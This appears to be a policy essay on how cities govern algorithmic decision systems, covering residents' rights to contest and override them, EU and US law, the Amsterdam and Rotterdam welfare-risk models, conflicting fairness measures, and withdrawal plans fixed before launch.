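Discussion changes what people say. In one part of the project, 12 people in three focus groups rated photographs of streets alone, discussed them, and then gave a rating as a group. The group ratings differed from the averages of the individual ones because people noticed new details, changed their minds or reinterpreted a criterion. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis that brings the Montréal studies together, reports that people agreed more about some visible features than about social qualities such as inclusivity. Discussion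 brought them closer on some criteria but left them divided on others. The groups were too small to show much about how Montréal as a whole would divide, but the results suggest that a city shouldn't treat an opinion poll and a panel's verdict as interchangeable.

A second Montréal project showed that people can agree they want "safety" but disagree about what makes a place safe. When a prompt mentioned safety, an image generator could produce pictures of public spaces with police or security guards. Some people would feel safer there, but others, who have had different experiences with the police, would feel less safe. A program that scored every image on "safety" could count the police or guards as an improvement for everyone.

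Mushkani's answer is a "right to AI" in public space, meaning a right to take part in governing these systems and not a right to use them. Mushkani lists six entitlements for residents:

- notice that a system is in use
- a share of the power to decide about it
- documents they can understand
- a way to contest it and get a remedy
- data collection that doesn't exploit them
- results that preserve differences between groups

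Mushkani turns these into a procedure with a checkpoint at each of five stages, from defining the problem to renewing or retiring the system. For instance, the project team needs an analysis of the system's errors before starting a pilot, and unacceptable error rates for particular groups or areas are a reason to pause. Standing panels of residents, called "deliberative cells", keep the value register of measurable and disputed criteria up to date. The panels can recommend a pause, and a council committee approves changes to the system's permitted uses.

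The Montréal studies provide evidence about how people judge streets and images, but not about whether this procedure works. Standing panels could easily lose members after the first year, or end up with the same few articulate people who already attend meetings. At some point the city also has to stop recording disagreement and choose. A register that lists "longest journey" as disputed can't determine where the clinic should go, though it can stop the council from claiming that the score settled the matter.

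### What a resident can contest

A resident who objects to a plan can mean several things, and each requires a different response from the city. The table uses the example of a program that chooses which fire stations to close.

| Target of the objection | Example | What the city must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Data | "Your map shows a bridge that closed last year." | The data for her area, and staff who can correct it and run the program again |
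| Objective | "The score counts minutes but ignores how many people here can't leave a building unaided." | The formula and weights, the reasons for them, and a body that can change them |
| Rule | "You shouldn't close stations just because they get few calls." | The alternatives it rejected, and a political decision |
| Outcome | "My father's care home is now 14 minutes from a fire engine." | An official who can offer a remedy, such as sprinklers or an exception |

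Objections to data are the easiest to settle if people can see the data. In 2017 the Netherlands' Council of State, its highest general administrative court, ruled on permits that relied on AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen farms and other sources deposit on nature reserves. The judges worried that such a program could become a black box to anyone challenging a permit. They required the government to publish its choices, data and assumptions in full, in time, and without being asked.

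But correcting an error for some residents can hurt others. If correcting the data about a bridge keeps one station open, the program may close another, whose neighbours thought it would stay open. The city should collect corrections before it adopts the plan, rerun the program once, and show what changed.

Residents who object to the program's objective need a justification, meaning reasons to think the result is good, as well as an explanation of how the program reached it.

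Objections to a rule often go to the wrong people. Alfrink and colleagues interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI, and some described development teams that answered residents' emails although they had no authority over the policy. If the complaint is about policy, the city has to change the policy before anyone changes the software. A newly elected council may also change a policy while the old one stays in the code, because nobody routinely updates it. A city could prevent this by recording which council decision authorised each weight and checking that record whenever the council changes a policy.

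Before the interviews, the civil servants watched a short film about an imaginary camera car that finds rubbish on the street. In the film, a resident reads an explanation of the system, contacts the city through a built-in channel, discusses her concern with an official and agrees with him on what to do. The civil servants said that individuals notice how a system affects them but can rarely tell whether it fails across the city, and may not know that software was involved. Staff can misunderstand the system too. One interviewee said that colleagues had described a score of 0.8 on a technical measure of overlap as 80 per cent accuracy.

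They also worried about "reporting inequality". Wealthier neighbourhoods in Amsterdam report more stray rubbish and get better service as a result. The real pilot behind the film was partly meant to correct this, but a system that changed its routes with every complaint could bring it back. Some interviewees thought a change was still justified if it helped most people.

The city can learn from complaints without rewarding whoever complains most. When a resident reports a closed bridge, staff should check every bridge on the map, including those in districts where residents never write in. Complaints then help the city find problems without determining how much each district receives.

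### A right to override

Some systems act too often for anyone to object to each decision. A traffic controller may change the lights thousands of times a day. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a power to pause such systems and switch to a safe alternative that engineers have tested in advance.

An engineer on duty can stop the system for up to four hours if there is immediate danger. A municipal controller can pause it for up to 72 hours if the system crosses a limit on fairness, accessibility or service quality. One suggested limit applies when a protected group suffers at least 1.2 times as much harm as everyone else, relative to its normal use of the service. A civic board with community members can hold the system for up to 30 days if the harm is serious or persistent. Any resident can request a pause but can't order one, so the "right to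 override" belongs mainly to officials and the board.

The accompanying audit is meant to settle the details before an emergency. Engineers and community organisations first work through scenarios on maps and agree on limits and fallbacks. The program then runs in "shadow mode" to test the alarms, and nobody carries out its decisions. The participants rehearse an incident, and the city publishes its reasons for going ahead. After a real incident, staff look for causes without assigning blame and publish a report.

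Mushkani tested the override in three simulations. In a community centre, the heating program turned the temperature down at 20:00 although older people stayed until 22:00. The override prevented the two uncomfortable hours and used 77 extra kilowatt-hours, about 1 per cent of the building's total for the period. In a grid of junctions, the fallback gave pedestrians a turn in every cycle. Their mean wait fell from 102.8 to 54.6 seconds, while the mean delay for vehicles rose from 48.2 to 54.2 seconds. With one person per vehicle, this saves time overall if there is at least one pedestrian for every eight vehicles.

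The third simulation was of a power shortage. The original program cut off customers with medical or accessibility needs 5.61 times as heavily as others, relative to their demand. The override reduced that ratio to 0.69 with the same total cut. The other customers then lost about 1.45 times as much relative to their demand, which would break the 1.2 limit if it also protected them. Their lost supply rose from 26.8 to 62.3 megawatt-hours. Sparing people who depend on medical equipment is reasonable, but making others lose this much more power to do so is a social judgement that a city should make openly before a shortage.

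All three simulations used invented data. Community organisations helped define the safeguards but didn't endorse the numerical limits. Another weakness of the proposal is that every pause, except the engineer's emergency stop, has to be based on something the city measures. If the city doesn't measure how long wheelchair users wait at a crossing, a long wait can't trigger a pause.

An override suits systems that can return to a safe state. Traffic lights can go back to a fixed timetable within minutes, but a city can't pause a clinic it has already built in the wrong place. For policy design, the nearest equivalent is the power to pause a plan before it takes effect.

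### The law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises. Even then, people generally have safeguards, such as the right to ask for human intervention or contest the decision.

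A decision can count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs off on it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, made an automated decision when it produced a score that a lender relied on heavily. A city whose officials simply follow a program's advice on individual cases could face the same argument.

The article is poorly suited to general policies because it protects an identified person from a decision about that person. Parents may be able to invoke it when a program assigns their child to a school. But a program that sets the opening hours of all 133 schools in a district makes no decision about any particular pupil, even though a pupil's family may have to rearrange its whole day.

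The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. It lists high-risk uses, and several of them are common in cities:

- deciding whether people get public benefits and essential services
- assigning pupils to schools
- prioritising emergency calls or dispatching fire engines, police and ambulances
- serving as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity

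The list covers a program that decides which fire engine to send. It doesn't mention siting clinics, zoning land or setting school timetables, so a program that decides which fire station to close permanently probably isn't covered. Some ordinary optimisation programs may not count as AI at all, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude certain well-established mathematical methods.

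For systems on the list, the Act requires risk management, records and effective human oversight. People affected by an individual decision can often demand an explanation of the system's role in it. Most of these protections were due in August 2026 but have been delayed. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

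American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr concluded that federal agencies' use of machine learning to decide cases and make rules can fit comfortably within existing law. Under one constitutional doctrine, Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the use of any power it delegates. Coglianese and Lehr argue that machine learning can meet this requirement because it needs a precisely stated objective. Courts have also been wary of delegating power to private parties because they may serve their own interests, but this concern doesn't apply to a program, which has no interests of its own.

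A precise objective may not be the one legislators had in mind, though. A statute that requires a fire department to protect the public doesn't specify whether to minimise the average response time or the longest. If an analyst chooses, the program follows a clear principle that no elected body gave it. Coglianese and Lehr also say that a legal use of machine learning isn't necessarily a wise one. They were writing about federal agencies, whereas a city gets its powers from its state, whose courts may have stricter rules on delegation.

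Some cities are adding their own rules. New York's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires agencies to report every year on tools that use machine learning or predictive analytics to make or support decisions affecting the public. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) reports 86 tools in 19 agencies in 2025, up from 31 in 11 agencies in 2022. Even if the list is complete, residents learn from it only which tools to ask about. The reporting requirement doesn't by itself give them a way to challenge a tool's objective or stop its use.

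In *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use*, Cortez (2026) reports that councillors in Somerville, a city next to Boston, introduced a draft ordinance in November 2026 that would ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions. A ban is easier to enforce than a duty to keep "meaningful" control, but officials can avoid it if they can describe the software as only giving advice.

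The United Nations published the newest guidance, a toolbox for "people-centred" smart cities, on 4 November 2026 under its United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC) initiative. U4SSC's *Working Group 8 on Guiding Principles and Frameworks for People-Centred Smart Cities* describes the toolbox as a reference for planners and policymakers. The toolbox has no legal force, so residents can't appeal to it in court. Málaga, Dubai and Baghdad are the first pilot cities, and the UN has invited others to try the guidance in 2027.

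*New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities* (2026), a UN press release carried by Adnkronos, gives four core rules: cities should start from the urban problem instead of the technology, keep public decisions under meaningful human control, apply stronger safeguards where the possible effects are greater, and recognise that deciding against an AI system can be the responsible choice. The ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, says the guide also contains an eight-step process and templates. MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026) reports that the toolbox recommends consulting affected groups about high-impact uses and making sure that complaints reach someone with the authority to act.

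The last of these recommendations would have the most practical effect, because complaining to someone who can't change anything is of little use. The rule on human control is about as vague as "keep a human in the loop". Residents could rely on the toolbox's recommendations only if their city wrote them into local law.

### When there is no decision to appeal

Suppose a program designs a new clinic network, the city adopts it, and a family's nearest clinic is now 14 minutes away. Staff applied the plan correctly, so a complaint would fail. Neither Article 22 nor the AI Act's right to an explanation helps, because nobody made a decision about this family.

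In two cases about Denver, the US Supreme Court distinguished between charges on individual property owners and rules that affect many people. In 1908 it held that the city had to give owners a hearing before charging them individually for paving a street. In 1915 it held that owners had no constitutional right to be heard on an order that raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule covers so many people, their rights are protected "by their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule".

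This reasoning makes sense if the people who make the rule answer to voters, and it gets weaker as officials leave more of the rule to a program. A resident can still vote against the councillors who allowed this, but if none of them chose the weights or looked at the alternatives, no one she can vote out made the decision she objects to. The law gives residents the least individual protection against general rules because it assumes political control will make up for it, and careless delegation removes some of that control.

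Judges can sometimes review the rule itself. Dutch residents, for instance, can appeal against zoning plans, though not directly against most general regulations. But a court usually asks whether the city followed the law and gave adequate reasons, and will seldom rule that the city should have given more weight to the longest journey.

A city can let residents object to a plan before it takes effect. It would publish the draft with the formula, the weights, the closest alternatives and what each district would lose, and answer the main objections in writing. If enough people signed a petition, the council would have to vote again on the weights or the plan. Existing arrangements would stay in place until that vote. Petitions would cause delay, and opponents with time and money would use them, so the city should allow only one per plan and exempt emergencies.

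A signature threshold based on all residents can be hard for a small group to reach. In the earlier example, with 9,000 people in area A and 1,000 in area B, a threshold of 5 per cent of all residents is 500 signatures. If only the people of B lose from the plan, half of them, counting children, would have to sign. A threshold of 5 per cent of the people whose journeys get longer would require 50 signatures.

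## Monitoring a system in use and withdrawing it

Tests before launch can only show how a program performs in the city as it was then. The city changes afterwards, partly because of the program, so someone has to keep checking the results. The city also has to be able to switch the program off.

### How a sound program goes wrong

One cause is that residents adapt. Suppose a city ranks restaurants for inspection by their past violations and publishes the formula. An owner with a bad record can close the business and register a new one at the same address, with no violations. Adapting isn't always harmful, because an owner who cleans the kitchen to get a better score is doing what the city wants. The warning sign is a change in the records without a change in the kitchens, such as a jump in new registrations at old addresses. The city could try keeping the formula secret. According to Tweakers'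 *Minister van Justitie*, a Dutch justice minister argued that publishing some algorithms in full could undermine investigations. That may be true of criminal investigations, but an inspection formula seldom stays secret for long, and the best-connected owners would probably learn it first.

A proxy can also stop tracking its goal without anyone gaming it. Suppose a fire department measures safety by response time and stops the clock when the engine reaches the building. If developers replace three-storey houses with thirty-storey towers, crews need several more minutes to reach the fire after the clock has stopped. Response times stay the same while fires do more damage. The department will notice only if it keeps measuring the damage, even though the program doesn't use that figure, and sees that the two measures no longer rise and fall together.

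A program's own decisions can distort the data it learns from. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 rented flats, of which 200 have dangerous wiring. The program sends inspectors to 300 flats in the first district and 100 in the second. If they pick flats at random within each district, they will find about 60 faults in the first and 20 in the second. A model retrained on those totals will rate the first district three times as dangerous and send even more inspectors there. Recorded faults that rise and fall with the number of visits are a warning sign. A city can check for this distortion by reserving some visits for addresses drawn at random from the whole city.

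Rotterdam had such a random sample for its welfare checks. About 21 per cent of the cases in it had irregularities, according to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. The figure was about 50 per cent in the data the city used to train its risk model, because those data also included people singled out by tip-offs, targeted studies and the model itself.

Finally, officials can lose the skill to do without the program. If a city's traffic signals have retimed themselves for ten years, nobody may be left who can write a timing plan when a bridge closes. The department could test for this by switching the program off for one evening a year and timing how long staff need to get a safe plan running. If they need 20 minutes one year and three hours four years later, the city can no longer withdraw the program safely at short notice, even if its contract allows it. This drill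 is more informative than counting how often staff correct the program, because corrections may also fall when the program improves.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been using their own judgement, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. An investigation can mean handing over bank records or receiving an unannounced home visit, and it can delay money the applicant needs. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, find problems in a larger share of them, and choose cases with less bias than its caseworkers did. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

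The model turned 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, into a risk score. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The team chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each fact adds to the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that more than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

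The team first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch citizens than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Unusually, the city also measured its caseworkers' bias. They made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

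The team then reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. A case now counted for less if an applicant with a non-Western nationality had made a serious error, and for more if such an applicant had done nothing wrong. The team did the reverse for applicants with a Western nationality. This weakened the link between nationality and error that the model could learn. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, which the city had not checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that correcting one bias could leave others in place, for example against migrant women.

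In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. The table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, in tests | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | About equal | Dutch |

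The model also failed at its main task. It led to more investigations than before, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off of 0.56 was too low, because the team had set it using data in which serious errors were far more common than among ordinary applicants. The team could easily have raised the cut-off, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

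Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article says they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced their screening, so the city could no longer compare its screening with theirs. This matters because the pilot's biases were in the same direction as the caseworkers'.

The project team wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said that he would have found such a biased pilot very difficult to justify. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants. In March 2022, before any live test, an advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates had called for an end to the experiment.

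### Fairness measures that conflict

Amsterdam judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It could have used several other measures, and they often give conflicting results.

Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B apply for welfare. Half of A's applications and a fifth of B's contain serious errors. In both groups, a model flags 80 per cent of the applications with errors and 20 per cent of those without.

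| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 50 | 20 |
| Rightly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Share of the group flagged | 50% | 32% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 10% | 16% |
| Chance that an application without errors gets flagged | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that a flag is wrong | 20% | 50% |

People whose applications contain no errors have the same 20 per cent chance of being flagged in both groups, so by that measure the model is fair. But half of the flags in group B are wrong, compared with a fifth in group A. The city could require flags to be equally reliable in both groups, which would mean cutting B's wrong flags from 16 to 4. People in B without errors would then have a 5 per cent chance of being flagged, while those in A would still have a 20 per cent chance.

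The reason is a piece of arithmetic that holds for any such model:

wrong flags ÷ right flags = (chance of flagging an application without errors ÷ chance of flagging one with errors) × (applications without errors ÷ applications with errors)

If the model treats both groups alike, the first ratio is 0.25 for both. The second ratio is 1 for group A and 4 for group B, so flags must be less reliable in B. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But no model can close every gap while the underlying rates differ. Even one that made no mistakes would flag 50 people in A and 20 in B.

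Smart Check's original version had the same conflict. Among applicants who didn't need investigating, it flagged 44 per cent of the non-Dutch and 26 per cent of the Dutch. Yet its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants (40 per cent) than for non-Dutch applicants (33 per cent). These figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications in the data deserved investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. Nobody knows how much of that difference was real, because the model's training labels came from cases that caseworkers had already chosen to investigate.

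Amsterdam's preferred measure would count a model as fair if it wrongly flagged 14 per cent of each group. But with those underlying rates, among applicants who didn't need investigating, non-Dutch applicants would still be about a third more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants, because people who didn't need investigating make up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

Officials can't choose between these measures by calculation, because the measures protect different people. Equalising the risk for applications without errors protects people who filled in the form correctly. Equalising the reliability of flags matters more if officials treat a flag as evidence against someone. Amsterdam's officials chose their measure because a needless investigation does harm and they wanted to spread that harm evenly. That reason is defensible, but the choice belonged to the city council, which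 learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. A document from Gemeente Rotterdam, the municipality, quotes a similar argument from the city's court of audit, which checks how Rotterdam is run. The court says politicians have both the right and the duty to make moral choices about algorithms and shouldn't leave them to civil servants.

### Rotterdam's risk model

Rotterdam used a welfare model from 2017 to 2021 with far fewer checks. The model ranked the city's 30,000 or so recipients by risk, and each year officials called in about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, which used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

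Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and, through a mistake by the city, its training data. To see how a characteristic affected the scores, the journalists made two copies of the data that differed only in that characteristic. The model was 2.2 times as likely to rate people high-risk when the journalists marked everyone as speaking poor Dutch as when they marked everyone as speaking good Dutch. Age mattered most, and being young raised the score. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of that size would have included about 880, so the model was trained on very little evidence about young people.

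The city's evaluation found the model 50 per cent more accurate than picking people at random. If this refers to how often a check found something, the rate would rise from 21 to about 32 per cent, or roughly 105 more cases per 1,000 checks. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the model's error curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". A city might still want those 105 cases, but it would have to weigh them against whom the model was singling out. Rotterdam was poorly placed to do this. Its code included a test for whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology"), a 2021 report by the city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that the city didn't evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods, and that residents couldn't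 see what part the model had played in their selection.

Rotterdam last used the model in 2021, according to the city executive's letter to the council, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023). The dates therefore don't support the Pulitzer Center article's claim that the journalists' 2023 investigation forced the city to suspend it. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had changed the inputs four times and stopped using the model after its own assessments found bias it couldn't remove. The court of audit's criticism also came in 2021. Outside scrutiny seems to have mattered more for the successor, whose development the city had paused by June 2023.

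The letter also defends the old system, saying that the people selected had an ordinary periodic interview, not a fraud investigation, and that people chosen at random had the same interview. This is relevant to how serious the harm was. But Lighthouse Reports found that some checks led to home visits and that people had lost benefits over small errors, so it still matters if a model sends young people or people who speak Dutch poorly to these interviews more often.

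| | Amsterdam | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Live use | A few months in 2023 | 2017 to 2021 |
| What the city measured | Wrongful flags by group, for both model and caseworkers, and how often investigations found something | Accuracy compared with random selection, and bias in later internal assessments |
| Who could examine it | Outside advisers, welfare recipients' representatives and journalists, before the pilot | Mainly city staff, then auditors in 2021 and journalists later |
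| What ended it | Poor pilot results and an alderman's decision | Bias the city couldn't remove, in the year of a critical audit |

Rotterdam's model was far more complicated than Amsterdam's and ran much longer, but the most important difference is that Amsterdam looked for wrongful flags before and during live use. Nobody has compared the two models on the same measure, so it isn't clear that Amsterdam's was fairer.

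### Incomplete registers and purchased software

Residents and journalists can ask about a system only if they know it exists. The Netherlands has had a public register of government algorithms since 2022. Security.NL's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wil verplicht algoritmeregister voor publieke sector* reports that the register listed 1,369 algorithms and that the Dutch data protection authority wants to make registration compulsory, because it is still largely voluntary.

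In October 2026 the Dutch government published two investigations of national bodies by its central audit service. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) argues that the lessons also apply to municipalities, which use the same algorithm register and often buy their software. The auditors checked 37 register entries from ten organisations. The field for weighing pros and cons contained almost only pros, two thirds of the entries left the impact assessment field empty, and outsiders could not follow a third of the entries. Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two called this a blind spot. It was also unclear whether the developer or the user should register a system.

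Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, listed in the Algorithm Register as *Researchworthiness*, has one of the same faults. It correctly lists the model as out of use since September 2023. But a version from September 2025 still describes the model as treating groups more equally and choosing cases better than caseworkers do, and it leaves out the results of the pilot. This could mislead someone in another city who is considering a similar model.

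Buyers of software may also be unable to check it. The municipality of Nissewaard, near Rotterdam, used a welfare algorithm from a company called Totta Data Lab. According to answers to parliamentary questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the research organisation TNO examined the program and found that it gave different results for the same input. TNO also found it hard to establish whether the supplier followed the rules on transparency. Nissewaard then stopped using the program. Any buyer can run the same files twice and compare the results without seeing the code, and a contract should guarantee the right to do so.

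### A withdrawal plan fixed before launch

Amsterdam's project team and its alderman drew opposite conclusions from the same pilot results. A city can avoid much of that kind of argument by writing a withdrawal plan before it launches a system. For example, it could write one for a program that moves fire engines between stations at night.

The plan should begin with a few measures for each neighbourhood, such as arrival times and how far fires have spread when the crew starts work. The fire department also needs to record them for some time before launch, since it will be hard to reconstruct later how well the old method worked.

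Thresholds can trigger false alarms when the numbers are small. Suppose a pilot like Amsterdam's covers 800 men and 800 women, and the model's long-run rate of wrongful flags is 10 per cent for both. In almost one pilot in five, chance alone would make the measured rate for one sex at least 22 per cent higher than for the other. Monitoring many neighbourhoods at once also makes false alarms more likely. If each of 20 neighbourhoods has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in any month, there will be at least one in 64 per cent of months. Requiring the same neighbourhood to exceed the limit two months running would cut this to about 5 per cent, provided one month's chance results don't affect the next, but a real problem would last a month longer. A sensible compromise is to open an inquiry after the first bad month and stop the program after the second, with an immediate stop for anything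 drastic, such as engines sent to a closed station.

The plan should also specify which official must stop the program when it crosses a threshold. It should identify the official by post, so that the duty doesn't lapse when she leaves. She shouldn't be the project manager, who will usually want more time to fix the program. One of the national bodies in the 2026 audit assigns responsibilities for each algorithm as well as for the whole organisation. Gemeente.nu notes that this takes more work but brings accountability closer to the people who use the system.

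She can only stop the program if something else can take over that night. For fire engines, that could be last year's deployment plan. Staff should update it whenever a station or main road changes, and practise using it in the yearly drill. If a company supplies the program, the city must own its data in a form that other software can read. For a program that sites clinics, the plan should cover what happens to sites the city has approved but not yet built.

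Finally, permission to use the program should expire after a fixed period, perhaps two years, unless the council votes to renew it. Otherwise a mediocre program that never crosses a threshold can run for decades. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a crude spreadsheet for rating welfare recipients that more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used over two decades. The spreadsheet counted driving a taxi as one sign of possible fraud. A renewal vote also forces someone to find out whether the program works. Tweakers' *Rekenkamer* describes a national audit in which organisations didn't know whether 35 per cent of the 120 AI systems in use were meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set a goal beforehand.

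### When the human process is worse

Stopping a program also harms people if the staff who take over do a worse job. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, found Amsterdam's decision to stop it difficult for this reason. The city returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

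A badly written threshold can end a program that does less harm than the fallback. Suppose caseworkers wrongly investigate 40 of every 1,000 women and 30 of every 1,000 men, and a program reduces this to 30 women and 20 men. Women were about 33% more likely than men to be wrongly investigated before the program, and are 50% more likely with it. A threshold based only on that ratio would end the program, although it was better for both sexes. A withdrawal plan should therefore limit the number of people harmed as well as the gap between groups, and compare both with the fallback.

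This objection is weaker in Smart Check's case, because the pilot increased investigations without finding problems noticeably more often. Even so, Amsterdam could have learned more before giving up by raising the cut-off, randomly assigning new applications to the model or to caseworkers for a few months, and comparing the errors. The welfare recipients' council would probably have objected to that trial as well. It had called the model disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, which is a reason to investigate fewer applications whether the model or caseworkers select them.

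If the city returns to a flawed human process, it should set a deadline for correcting that process too. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.
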